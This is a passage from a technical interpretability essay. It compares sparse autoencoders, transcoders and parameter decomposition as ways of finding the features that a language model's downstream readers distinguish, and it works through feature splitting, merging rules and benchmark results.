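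The condition on shared latents closely resembles the one on readers. The readers separate the factors if each factor is the only one common to all the supports that contain it. The SAE theorem requires the same isolation, but from pairs of inputs that activate different combinations of features, rather than from any number of readers that use different combinations.

The SAE conditions are hard to meet on real activations. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on Pythia 160M. For TopK SAEs with different seeds, the average similarity of matched directions was 0.81, but the sets of latents active on the same input overlapped by only 0.40 (the number shared divided by the number active in either). Allowing negative values raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.63. The version with the lowest reconstruction error, which also used a more powerful encoder, scored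 only 0.80 and 0.38, although it had been almost perfectly stable on synthetic data. Its error was still about 15% of the squared length of the activations, so it was not close to the theorem's limit.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic result for a simple SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights. This SAE recovers all the true features in general only when they are so rare that hardly any input activates two. In one example, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and have the values 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. Linear readers can't recover the two values either, because the activation contains only their difference.

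Zhou and Klindt have two further results. The first combines the readers' use of the activation with sparsity, and it allows superposition. The output layer determines which part of the activation matters. If at most k hidden variables are active at once, and the map from them to that part sends no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero, each activation has only one explanation with at most k active variables. The readers determine the subspace, and finding the features within it still requires dictionary learning on the activations. The second result doesn't need sparse inputs. When there are exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, non-negative activations of minimal average size give each neuron a single variable. This could apply to MLP neurons, but not to the residual stream, whose entries can be negative.

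Sparse activations and sparse readers can also lead to different features. In the example of red and blue squares and circles, an SAE with four latents gives each object its own latent. A reader that responds only to colour or only to shape would need two of those latents, but just one coordinate in a basis of colour and shape. Nelson and colleagues' theorem would not resolve this, because it compares SAEs with the same number of latents and the same number active, and the researcher still has to choose both numbers.

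## How large the refinement becomes

In the example of red and blue squares and circles, there are four objects and four properties, two colours and two shapes. With more colours or shapes, the objects outnumber the properties. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Their small SAE has six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and uses two of them to reconstruct a blue square. Their larger SAE has nine latents, one per coloured shape, and uses only one at a time.

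The nine latents are the cells formed by overlaying a reader of colour and a reader of shape, and the six are coordinate features. Both sets keep every distinction the readers make, but their sizes grow at very different rates.

### Cells multiply, features add

If n readers each sort the activations into m classes, their common refinement has up to mⁿ cells, because every combination of classes may occur. If each reader instead contributes a list of features, the pooled list is as long as the separate lists combined, minus any duplicates. Ten attributes with three values each produce up to 59,049 cells but only 30 features.

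Neurons show the same gap. Suppose a neuron's output reveals only whether w·x + b is above zero. The boundary between its two classes is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. If N such boundaries lie in general position in a d-dimensional space, they cut it into

$$R(N,d)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N}{k}$$

cells. To see why, add one more hyperplane. The N existing ones cut it into R(N, d − 1) pieces, and each piece divides one existing cell in two, so R(N + 1, d) = R(N, d) + R(N, d − 1). Binomial coefficients obey the same rule, and a space without hyperplanes is a single cell.

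Ten neurons in three dimensions give 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 cells, compared with ten features, one per neuron. For a GPT-2 small layer, with 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons, the same kind of sum gives about 2^2487 cells, a number with 749 digits. This is an undercount because it treats each neuron as only on or off. An active ReLU neuron also passes on the value of w·x. Wherever 768 neurons with independent directions are active, those values together determine the activation, so every activation is its own cell.

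There are too many cells to list, and real text would leave nearly all of them empty. A trillion activations can occupy at most a trillion cells, so counting the occupied ones would mostly measure the size of the dataset. Identifying one of 2^2487 cells takes 2,487 bits, while giving the state of every neuron takes 3,072. The second label is only slightly longer, and each of its entries means the same thing on every input. A usable basis must therefore grow by addition, as the set of features does.

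The additive count is still large. An activation halfway up GPT-2 small has six layers of readers above it. If no readers share directions, each layer contributes the 5,376 directions counted earlier, and the output layer adds up to 768, for a total of 33,024, or 43 times the dimension of the activation. The total would be higher if a head used more features than it has dimensions, and lower if readers share directions. The weights determine this limit, whereas a researcher chooses the dictionary size of an SAE. How much sharing reduces the total in a trained network has to be measured.

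### Splitting weights into rank-one pieces

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from parameter decomposition, which decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied an adversarial version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 768-dimensional activations and 3,072 neurons per layer.

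They begin by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, or subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent takes an input x, computes the number V_c·x, and outputs that multiple of U_c. The matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The subcomponents and a remainder term sum exactly to the matrix, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.

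A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, takes the model's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and a value of 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. To enforce this meaning, training replaces W with

$$W'=\sum_c m_cU_cV_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

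and penalises any change in the model's predictions. The masks m_c come from two sources. Some are random, and an optimiser searches for others that damage the predictions as much as possible. Without this adversary, the team found masks within the permitted range that made the model worse than random guessing.

Two further penalties keep the description short. One lowers the total importance, so that few subcomponents matter on any input. The other grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent matters, which encourages the method to separate two unrelated functions that share a rank-one matrix.

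The masks discourage feature splitting. Suppose a matrix W responds to French text, and a decomposition splits it into W_a for French news and W_b for French recipes, each important only in its own context. On a news activation x, the result has to be right with W_b removed, so W_a x = Wx. It also has to be right with W_b switched back on, so W_a x + W_b x = Wx. Together these give W_b x = 0. The split survives only if the recipe piece reads nothing from news. (This simplifies a little, because the method compares the model's final predictions and not the output of each matrix.)

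The same condition permits useful divisions that depend on the data as well as the weights. For example, the weights of a neuron with w = d₁ + d₂ do not separate its two features on their own. If the features rarely occur together and d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, the piece that reads d₂ gives zero on inputs with only the first feature, and vice versa, so the method can list d₁ and d₂ as two read directions. If the features always occur together, the importance penalty favours leaving them as one.

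### How many subcomponents stay in use

The main run had room for 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices and ended with 9,972 in use, meaning each had an average importance above one millionth. About 205 mattered at a typical token position.

To test whether this number depends on capacity, the team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as much. They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens, a different threshold from the one used to get 9,972. All four runs ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents in use, and sparsity and reconstruction quality hardly changed.

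For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of latents. Per-layer transcoders write to the output of one layer, while cross-layer transcoders also write to later layers. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion for both types.

This is the best evidence so far that a decomposition tied to the network's computations can have an intrinsic size. It covers one small language model in detail, although Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in several toy models and a smaller language model. The size also depends on choices made in applying the method. The penalty on total importance is one of the method's most sensitive settings, and the capacity test held it and the other settings fixed.

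As a second check, the team looked for splitting directly by measuring the share of latents in a smaller dictionary that had more than one close match in a larger one (a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the directions they write). The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for subcomponents. The subcomponent figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because subcomponents from different runs seldom resemble each other, and a method whose runs found unrelated directions would also have few double matches.

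The level of agreement between runs with different random seeds confirms this concern. To measure it, the team found the most similar direction in another run for each direction in one run, then averaged the similarities.

| Method | Trained to preserve | Average best match across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents, read directions | Final predictions | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, written directions | Final predictions | 0.48 |
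| Subcomponents, whole rank-one matrices | Final predictions | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders | Final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Final predictions | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders | Each MLP's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Each MLP's output | 0.61 |

Untrained subcomponents score 0.13 on read directions and 0.01 on whole matrices, so training does make the runs more similar. But at a similarity of 0.52, the runs are still far from finding the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a whole space of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single true one. That would be a problem for the refinement, since uniqueness is the reason for proposing it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE latents still span a reproducible subspace. Running the same test on read directions would show whether the runs find different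 subspaces or only different axes within the same subspaces.

### From subcomponents to a dictionary for all readers

In each layer, the query, key, value and MLP input matrices read the residual stream, and the other two matrices read the outputs of the heads and neurons. Pooling the read directions V_c of the first four matrices over all later layers gives an approximate dictionary for an activation's readers. Every direction in this dictionary affects the model's predictions on some input, which is not guaranteed for the directions of an SAE fitted to activations.

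Pooling also gives a single entry to a direction that several heads use, because the method treats the query matrices of a layer's six heads as one matrix. Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head. In the second layer, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on more than 96% of tokens, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. A list compiled head by head would contain that query direction several times.

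Attention in the second layer reads 289 directions, because 15 query, 48 key and 226 value subcomponents are in use. With no sharing and no unused directions, the three matrices would contribute 768 each, or 2,304 in total. The layer has 848 subcomponents. Subtracting those 289 and the 97 that write the heads' output leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices, so the whole layer reads at most 751 directions of the residual stream, fewer than the stream's 768 dimensions. This layer is the extreme case, since the other three use between 1,943 and 3,709 subcomponents.

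The pooled list is still not a common refinement. The method decomposes each matrix separately, so a direction that two layers read appears twice, usually in slightly different versions. The team also left out the output matrix, which is a reader too. Finally, the method counts a subcomponent only if it changes the final predictions. That may be an improvement, but the common refinement is defined to keep every distinction a reader makes, including those that a later layer cancels.

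The list is not complete either. When the team kept only subcomponents with nonzero importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The importance values also contain errors. The adversary moved the predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.83 with 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 with 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly removable subcomponents matter a great deal.

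Full robustness is probably the wrong target, though. In a network with superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise of many circuits mostly cancels. An adversary can change the output by removing only the circuits with negative noise, so that the remaining noise adds up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use one mask for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it can't tune the mask to the noise on a single input. How much robustness to require is an open question. A stricter test requires more pieces, as a stricter tolerance does in the linear and noisy cases.

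### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

SAE training can also use information from the readers without decomposing the weights. The end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* are an early example. The researchers trained three kinds of SAE on the activation that enters layer 6 of GPT-2 small (the seventh of its 12 layers), each with 46,080 latents. One kind reconstructs the activation, another preserves only the final predictions, and the third preserves the predictions and the activations of later layers. The table compares one SAE of each kind, chosen because they raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

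| What the SAE preserves | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Taking downstream effects into account more than halves the number of active latents for the second kind and nearly halves it for the third. The third kind also has the fewest latents in use, partly because it splits features less. It has latents that respond to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts, while the ordinary SAE has separate ones for phrases such as "led by" and "posted by". It also leaves out directions that matter little downstream. At layer 10, one cluster of latents points away from the activations' main direction of variation, and the researchers found this direction to be of low functional importance. The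 cluster contains 593 latents of the ordinary SAE and only two of the third kind.

The activation in this experiment has exactly the six layers of readers counted earlier, so the additive limit of 33,024 directions applies to it. The 15,000 latents in use are less than half of that limit. This comparison does not measure sharing, because the number of latents in use depends on the training settings, rising with dictionary size and falling with higher learning rates. Which kind of SAE has more latents in use also depends on how the SAEs are matched. When the researchers matched them on active latents instead of loss, the kind that preserves only the predictions had 25,000 latents in use, compared with 21,000 for the ordinary kind.

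Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, greatly reduced the compute this approach needs by training an SAE to reconstruct activations as usual and adding the prediction term only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE in place. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. Applying a rank-2 adapter to the SAE, a very small correction, gave more than half of the benefit. Results on a suite of practical SAE tests were mixed.

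Karvonen's finding suggests that the readers' information mostly adjusts the latents an ordinary SAE already has. This is encouraging for making SAEs more accurate, but the dictionary doesn't get smaller, because he fixed its size in advance.

Bushnaq and colleagues' end-to-end transcoders show a deeper problem with testing only the final predictions. Per-layer transcoders that replaced all four MLPs raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, as in training. When each transcoder instead received activations containing the errors of the earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. The latents had learned to fit one arrangement of the network rather than what each MLP computes. The subcomponents were less accurate than the best transcoders under matched conditions, but their loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three arrangements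 tested.

Together with the seed comparisons, these results pose a problem for the refinement. Methods that reconstruct activations give more consistent features across seeds, but the number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher picks. Methods that preserve only the network's predictions describe its behaviour with fewer active units, but those units are less consistent across seeds. SAEs that also match later activations do better on both counts, and two seeds give similar features. Later activations contain what each layer of readers wrote, so matching them constrains the readers one layer at a time. This is closer to the refinement than a single test at the output.

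### Merging near-duplicates

Any pooled dictionary needs a rule for deciding when two entries are the same. The obvious choice is a cosine threshold. If two readers have unit read directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7, replacing both with the unit vector midway between them can change each reading by up to 40% of the activation's length. At a similarity of 0.99, the limit is 7%. The change would be far smaller for most activations, but a threshold of 0.7, which is common in comparisons of SAEs, is loose for a dictionary meant to preserve what readers distinguish.

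A cosine between directions also ignores what the readers do with them. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures: the similarity of two latents' decoder directions, of their activation patterns, and of their effects on the model's output. They prove that the first two are independent, since latents with identical directions may never be active together, and latents with perpendicular directions may always be. If the map from activation to output is linear, with matrix J, the third measure is a product:

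$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k)=\rho(j,k)\cdot\frac{\langle Jd_j,Jd_k\rangle}{\|Jd_j\|\,\|Jd_k\|}$$

where d_j and d_k are the decoder directions and ρ measures how much the two latents' activations coincide. Taking J to be all the linear readers stacked together turns the second factor into a test for the refinement. For example, if the only reader uses the first coordinate, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but have the same effect, and the factor equals 1.

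When a larger SAE splits one latent into two, the two never fire together, so the first factor, ρ, is 0. Their causal similarity is then zero even if every reader responds identically to their directions. A merging rule for the refinement should therefore use only the second factor and apply it to each reader separately. If the readers were combined, one with large outputs could hide a distinction made by one with small outputs.

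Other methods merge latents by meaning or prevent duplicates during training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) describes each latent by the average embedding of the words it favours, then clusters these averages into a smaller set of topics. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that relies on the activations having a higher combined norm when several latents share one feature. Neither method uses the readers, so either could merge two latents that some head distinguishes.

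Description length offers a more principled rule, which is to prefer whichever dictionary allows the shortest message. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations and bound the number of bits per activation by

$$\mathrm{DL}\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

where L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits per value and D is the dictionary size. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw coordinates takes 5,376 bits, although the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

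They also consider the extreme case of splitting, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculate that it takes 13,993 bits. This appears to be a mistake, because their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006 bits, and 13,993 is 7 multiplied by 1,999. With the correction, this dictionary still takes more bits than the SAE but fewer than the raw coordinates, whereas the published figure puts it last.

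In practice, nobody would need a latent for every possible text. A dictionary that memorised a billion observed activations would need only about 30 bits to name one, far fewer than the SAE needs. But the formula leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues set aside as a one-off. A memorising dictionary grows with the data. At 7 bits per coordinate, it stores 5,376 bits for each activation, and with the bits to name the activation, that is more than the raw coordinates take. The SAE's 25,000 directions, spread over a billion activations, add only about a seventh of a bit per activation. A description-length rule for the refinement has to include dictionary storage, or it will choose cells.

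Ayonrinde and colleagues work out when adding a third latent for "A and B" shortens the description of two yes-or-no features, A and B. Each latent takes H(p) bits, the entropy of an event with probability p, where p is how often the latent is active. Adding the third latent changes the set to "A only", "B only" and "both", and at most one of these is active at a time. Suppose A and B each occur 10% of the time. If they are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits and three take 0.954, so keeping the features separate is shorter. If they occur together 5% of the time, three latents take only 0.859 bits, so adding the combined latent is shorter. A sparsity penalty would favor three latents in both cases, because the average number active is always lower.

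The rule is less reliable for colours and shapes. If all nine combinations are equally likely and the code treats every latent as a separate yes-or-no event, six latents take 5.51 bits and nine take 4.53, so the cells are preferred. The six-latent code is longer because it uses extra bits to encode that a red object is not blue. If the code instead assumes that each object has exactly one colour and one shape, the six features need 2 × log₂ 3, or 3.17 bits, the same as naming one cell out of nine. The six features are then preferred because their dictionary is smaller. Whether description length selects cells or features can therefore depend on how much structure the code allows.

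Bushnaq and colleagues use description length to group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. Each time a group matters, they charge log₂ k bits to name it among k groups, plus α for every rank-one matrix in it. For two single subcomponents that matter equally often, merging lowers the cost if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where q is the probability that one matters given that the other does. With 10,000 groups, α = 1 merges any pair that coincides more than about 13% of the time, and α = 10 requires about 60%. The team did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because the single subcomponents were already easy to interpret. This rule finds parts that work together, but it can't undo splitting. Two fragments of one feature that never matter on the same input have q = 0, so no positive α merges them.

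All these codes measure the description length of an activation, or of the weights in use on an input. Because the refinement is defined by readers, its description should also include which features each reader uses. Suppose there are six readers, one for each of three colours and three shapes. With nine latents, one for each coloured shape, each reader depends on three latents, which makes 18 connections. With six features, one for each colour and shape, there are only six connections. Including connections in the description length therefore favours the six features, even where the code for activations favours the nine latents. This amounts to the preference for sparse readers that Lachapelle and colleagues used to determine a basis. It still requires deciding how much connections, dictionary entries and errors in the readers' outputs count relative to one another. Bushnaq and colleagues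 acknowledge that they lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is, so for now that choice has to be made by hand.

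## Feature splitting and Matryoshka SAEs compared with the refinement

When a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones, the split is justified under the refinement if some reader responds differently to the new latents. Otherwise, the original latent was enough.

### Three predictions

Let d_j and d_k be the decoder directions of two latents that replaced a single latent, and let M_r be the matrix of a linear reader r. Swapping one latent for the other at activation value f changes the reader's output by f·M_r(d_j − d_k). The refinement merges the two latents exactly when this change is zero for every reader.

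Three predictions follow for any dictionary that tracks the refinement. Splitting should stop once the dictionary contains every direction the readers use, because the weights contain a limited number of them. Any two latents should differ in their effect on at least one reader. Runs with different random seeds should agree, except within blocks of coordinates that the readers leave undetermined, because an SAE's seed does not affect the network's weights.

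Ordinary SAEs train without any information about readers, so they could fail all three tests without refuting the proposal. Comparing them with the refinement can still show whether their features split along the distinctions readers use anyway, or mostly in ways that reduce the training loss. Failures would be more serious in a method that uses information about the readers. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition passes the size test, since the number of subcomponents in use stayed flat as capacity grew, but runs with different seeds agree only loosely.

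### Testing one split

Suppose activations have three coordinates. Reader 1 reads the first, reader 2 reads the second, and no reader uses the third. A small SAE has a latent with direction (1, 0, 0), and a larger SAE replaces it with four latents.

| Latent | Output of reader 1 | Output of reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3, 0) | 1 | 0.3 |
| (1, −0.3, 0) | 1 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0, 0.3) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −0.3) | 1 | 0 |

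No reader separates the last two latents, so the refinement merges them and keeps three. The obvious replacement for the pair is their average, (1, 0, 0), which is the latent the small SAE started with.

If the four directions are equally common and each activation equals one of them, four latents reconstruct every activation exactly. The three merged latents leave an average squared error of 0.045, about 4% of the activations' squared length, all of it in the coordinate that no reader uses. An SAE with spare latents will therefore keep the fourth, because it reduces reconstruction error.

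Cosine similarity, the usual way to match latents, gives almost the opposite of the correct result in this example. The two latents that should merge have a cosine similarity of 0.83, but each has a similarity of 0.92 to both (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, −0.3, 0), which reader 2 tells apart from them. A threshold of 0.9 would merge four pairs that a reader separates and keep apart the only pair that no reader separates.

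Comparing each reader's responses by cosine, as suggested by the causal similarity measure of Suvorikova and colleagues, isn't quite enough either. The directions (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0) have a cosine of 1 under each reader, yet reader 2 responds twice as strongly to the second. The test has to compare the outputs themselves, with the latents at matched scales.

The test determines which latents can merge, but the three that remain don't necessarily need separate dictionary entries. They correspond to the values 0.3, 0 and −0.3 of a single coordinate. If that coordinate also took the values 0.1 and 0.2, two more latents would pass the test, and a continuous coordinate would allow new latents without limit. The prediction that splitting stops therefore holds for coordinate features, of which this example has two, but not for latents that each represent one value.

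In a trained network, nearly every split would pass an exact version of the test. The value matrices of a single GPT-2 small layer may already determine the activation. If so, any two different directions produce different outputs in at least one reader. A practical version would replace f·d_j with f·d_k in the input to one reader at a time, on text where latent j is active, and divide the change in output by that output's usual variation. It also needs a control, because at a 1% threshold about 186 of the 18,648 readers would look sensitive by chance. For a split to pass, the largest response over all readers should exceed the largest response to random changes of the same length.

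Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran an intervention close to this test in *HiPACE*. They took families of words, such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear, from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In layer 6 of Pythia 160M, they added a direction for the parent category to the residual stream and measured how much the model's score for that category rose. Reversing the sign of the direction reversed the effect, and random directions had less effect. Adding the direction for a member produced the same median rise as adding the parent's.

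The split appears to have no separate effect on the network, but this measurement could hardly have found one, because a child's direction contains the parent's and both should raise the score for "fruit". A test of the split would need an output that differs between apple and pear, such as the scores of words that tend to follow one of them, or the attention of individual heads. Liu and Deng's removal experiments did measure individual heads, but they compared each latent with an unrelated partner, not with its siblings. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the activation to an explanation of the network's computation, and place claims near the top only if they rest on an intervention. By that standard, a cosine match between a small SAE's latent and a large SAE's latents supports only a weak claim about the split's function.

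### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues developed stitching to find out whether larger SAEs split old latents or add new ones. They trained eight SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

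They then moved latents between SAEs. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually lowered its reconstruction error, so the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Adding a reconstruction latent usually raised the error, because the stitched SAE represented the same thing twice. To avoid this, they linked similar latents across the two SAEs and swapped each connected group together.

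Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

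Swapping groups of reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents. The split latents seem to help mainly with sparsity, while the novel ones add the missing information. This fits the suspicion that many splits would not remain in the refinement but doesn't establish it, since a reader may well use a small difference that hardly affects reconstruction.

The SAEs also show whether the gains from enlarging the dictionary eventually stop. "Loss recovered" in the table measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, scaled so that 0 corresponds to setting the activation to zero and 1 to leaving it unchanged.

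| Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

The gains shrink as the SAEs grow, but they don't stop. At most four layers lie above this activation, and by the earlier count they read at most 4 × 5,376 + 768 = 22,272 directions if each head uses no more features than it has dimensions. A dictionary whose features matched those directions would stop improving at about that size. The SAEs kept improving well past it, although part of the improvement may come from read directions that the smaller SAEs lacked.

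Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE. In a finer partition, by contrast, each new cell lies inside exactly one old cell. A latent that resembles two smaller-SAE latents is a combination of coordinates, so a larger SAE that seems to be finding detail can be moving from coordinates towards cells.

### Decomposing the latents of a large SAE

To test for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using 2,304 meta-latents with an average of four active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

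The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. To check that its decompositions made sense, the team gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent out of five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Many meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder.

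The results are good evidence that many latents of a large SAE are approximately combinations of simpler ones. These combinations don't explain the other 45% of the variance, so they may miss part of each direction, and nobody checked whether any reader uses that part. If a neuron in a later layer responded to the missing part of the Einstein direction, replacing the latent with its meta-latents would change the neuron's output.

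Meta-SAEs also test for a different kind of atomicity from the one the readers define. If the readers use e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂, the pooled dictionary has an entry for each, and a meta-SAE could decompose the third into the first two. A dictionary built from readers would therefore fail the meta-SAE's test exactly where a reader uses a combination. Whether "Einstein" should be one feature or six depends on whether the geometry of the directions or their use matters more.

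### Splitting when there is nothing finer to find

A larger dictionary can lower the training loss even when the data have no finer structure. A simple case is a feature whose values are spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Days of the week and colours seem to have circular representations in language models. Suppose an SAE has N latents with directions spaced evenly around the circle. If activations are non-negative, four latents along the positive and negative axes can reconstruct every point exactly.

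If the SAE uses a ReLU and penalises the sum of its activations, each point is cheapest to rebuild from its two nearest latents. If it allows only one active latent, it uses the nearest one and makes an error. For a circle of radius 1, the averages over all points are

$$\text{sum of activations}=\frac{N}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{N},\qquad \text{squared error with one latent}=\frac12-\frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

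| Latents around the circle | Sum of activations, exact reconstruction | Squared error, one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 0.013 |

Both losses keep falling as N grows, even though the data contain only a uniform circle. An SAE trained with either rule will therefore use spare capacity to cut the circle into smaller arcs.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general results of this kind for features that occupy d dimensions. If at most k latents may be active for the feature, the number of latents needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with (d − k)/k, so extra latents are unnecessary only once k reaches d. They also prove that a true d-dimensional basis is unstable under the usual penalty on the sum of activations. A continuous path of decreasing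 loss leads from that basis to a dictionary that covers the feature with many nearly parallel directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise. Five standard types of SAE, each with 256 latents, spread a single shape over tens to hundreds of near-duplicate latents. Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative replaces each latent's single direction with a small subspace and limits how many subspaces may be active. It needed only one subspace for each shape. They prove that the best solution is unique up to the order of the subspaces and a rotation within each one. The refinement has the same freedom to rotate when all readers use a whole plane, and in both cases the feature is the plane.

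Some of the fragments may still match directions that readers use. A neuron that reads one direction in the plane and fires only when its reading exceeds 0.9 responds to points on the circle within about 26 degrees of that direction. If many neurons read the plane at different angles, as they might if each handles one day of the week, the pooled dictionary contains many directions in the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi treat the fragments as spurious, but the activations alone can't establish that, because the same circle could occur in a network with such neurons or in one without them.

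Families of related concepts give another reason for splitting. Zhang and colleagues model a family with a shared parent direction v and children v + αrᵢ, where the vectors rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other. If k children are active at once, a dictionary of children costs λk, where λ is the price of one active latent. A dictionary with only the parent costs λ for one active latent plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

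$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With k = 1, no value of λ meets this condition, so the loss of an SAE with enough latents is always lower with separate children. A mention of a fruit usually names one fruit, which suggests k = 1 is the common case in language. With α = 0.3, the children resemble the four latents in the worked example, and the loss favors splitting them whether or not any reader uses the difference.

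The formula matched the point at which one code became more efficient than the other in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues checked, with a median error of 2.6%. Trained TopK SAEs showed the crossover within one step of the number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's differences.

### Absorption and the SAEBench results

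In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept doesn't fire on some instances of that concept because more specific latents fire instead. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the opposite case, in which a general latent replaces the more specific ones.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose ordinary S-words have the activation p and one particular word has p + αr. An SAE can reconstruct that word with two latents, for p and r, or with a single latent for p + αr. Using one latent lowers the penalty by λ on every occurrence without losing accuracy, so the general latent for p doesn't fire on that word.

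A reader of p gives the same output on the special word as on any other S-word. In the refinement, it depends on one coordinate. In the absorbed dictionary, it depends on the general latent and on every latent that has absorbed an exception, so with 20 exceptions it depends on 21 latents.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured absorption and seven other properties of more than 200 SAEs of seven types. They trained the SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They measured absorption with first-letter classification, where the right answer is known.

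As dictionaries grew, the model's loss with the SAE in place and the quality of the latents' verbal descriptions generally improved for all SAE types. Absorption got worse for all of them, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Another test starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted association, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and removes the few latents most related to that association. Most types did worse on this test at larger sizes, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The pattern persisted when the team varied the number of latents removed, which suggests that it didn't arise only because a fixed number put larger dictionaries at a disadvantage.

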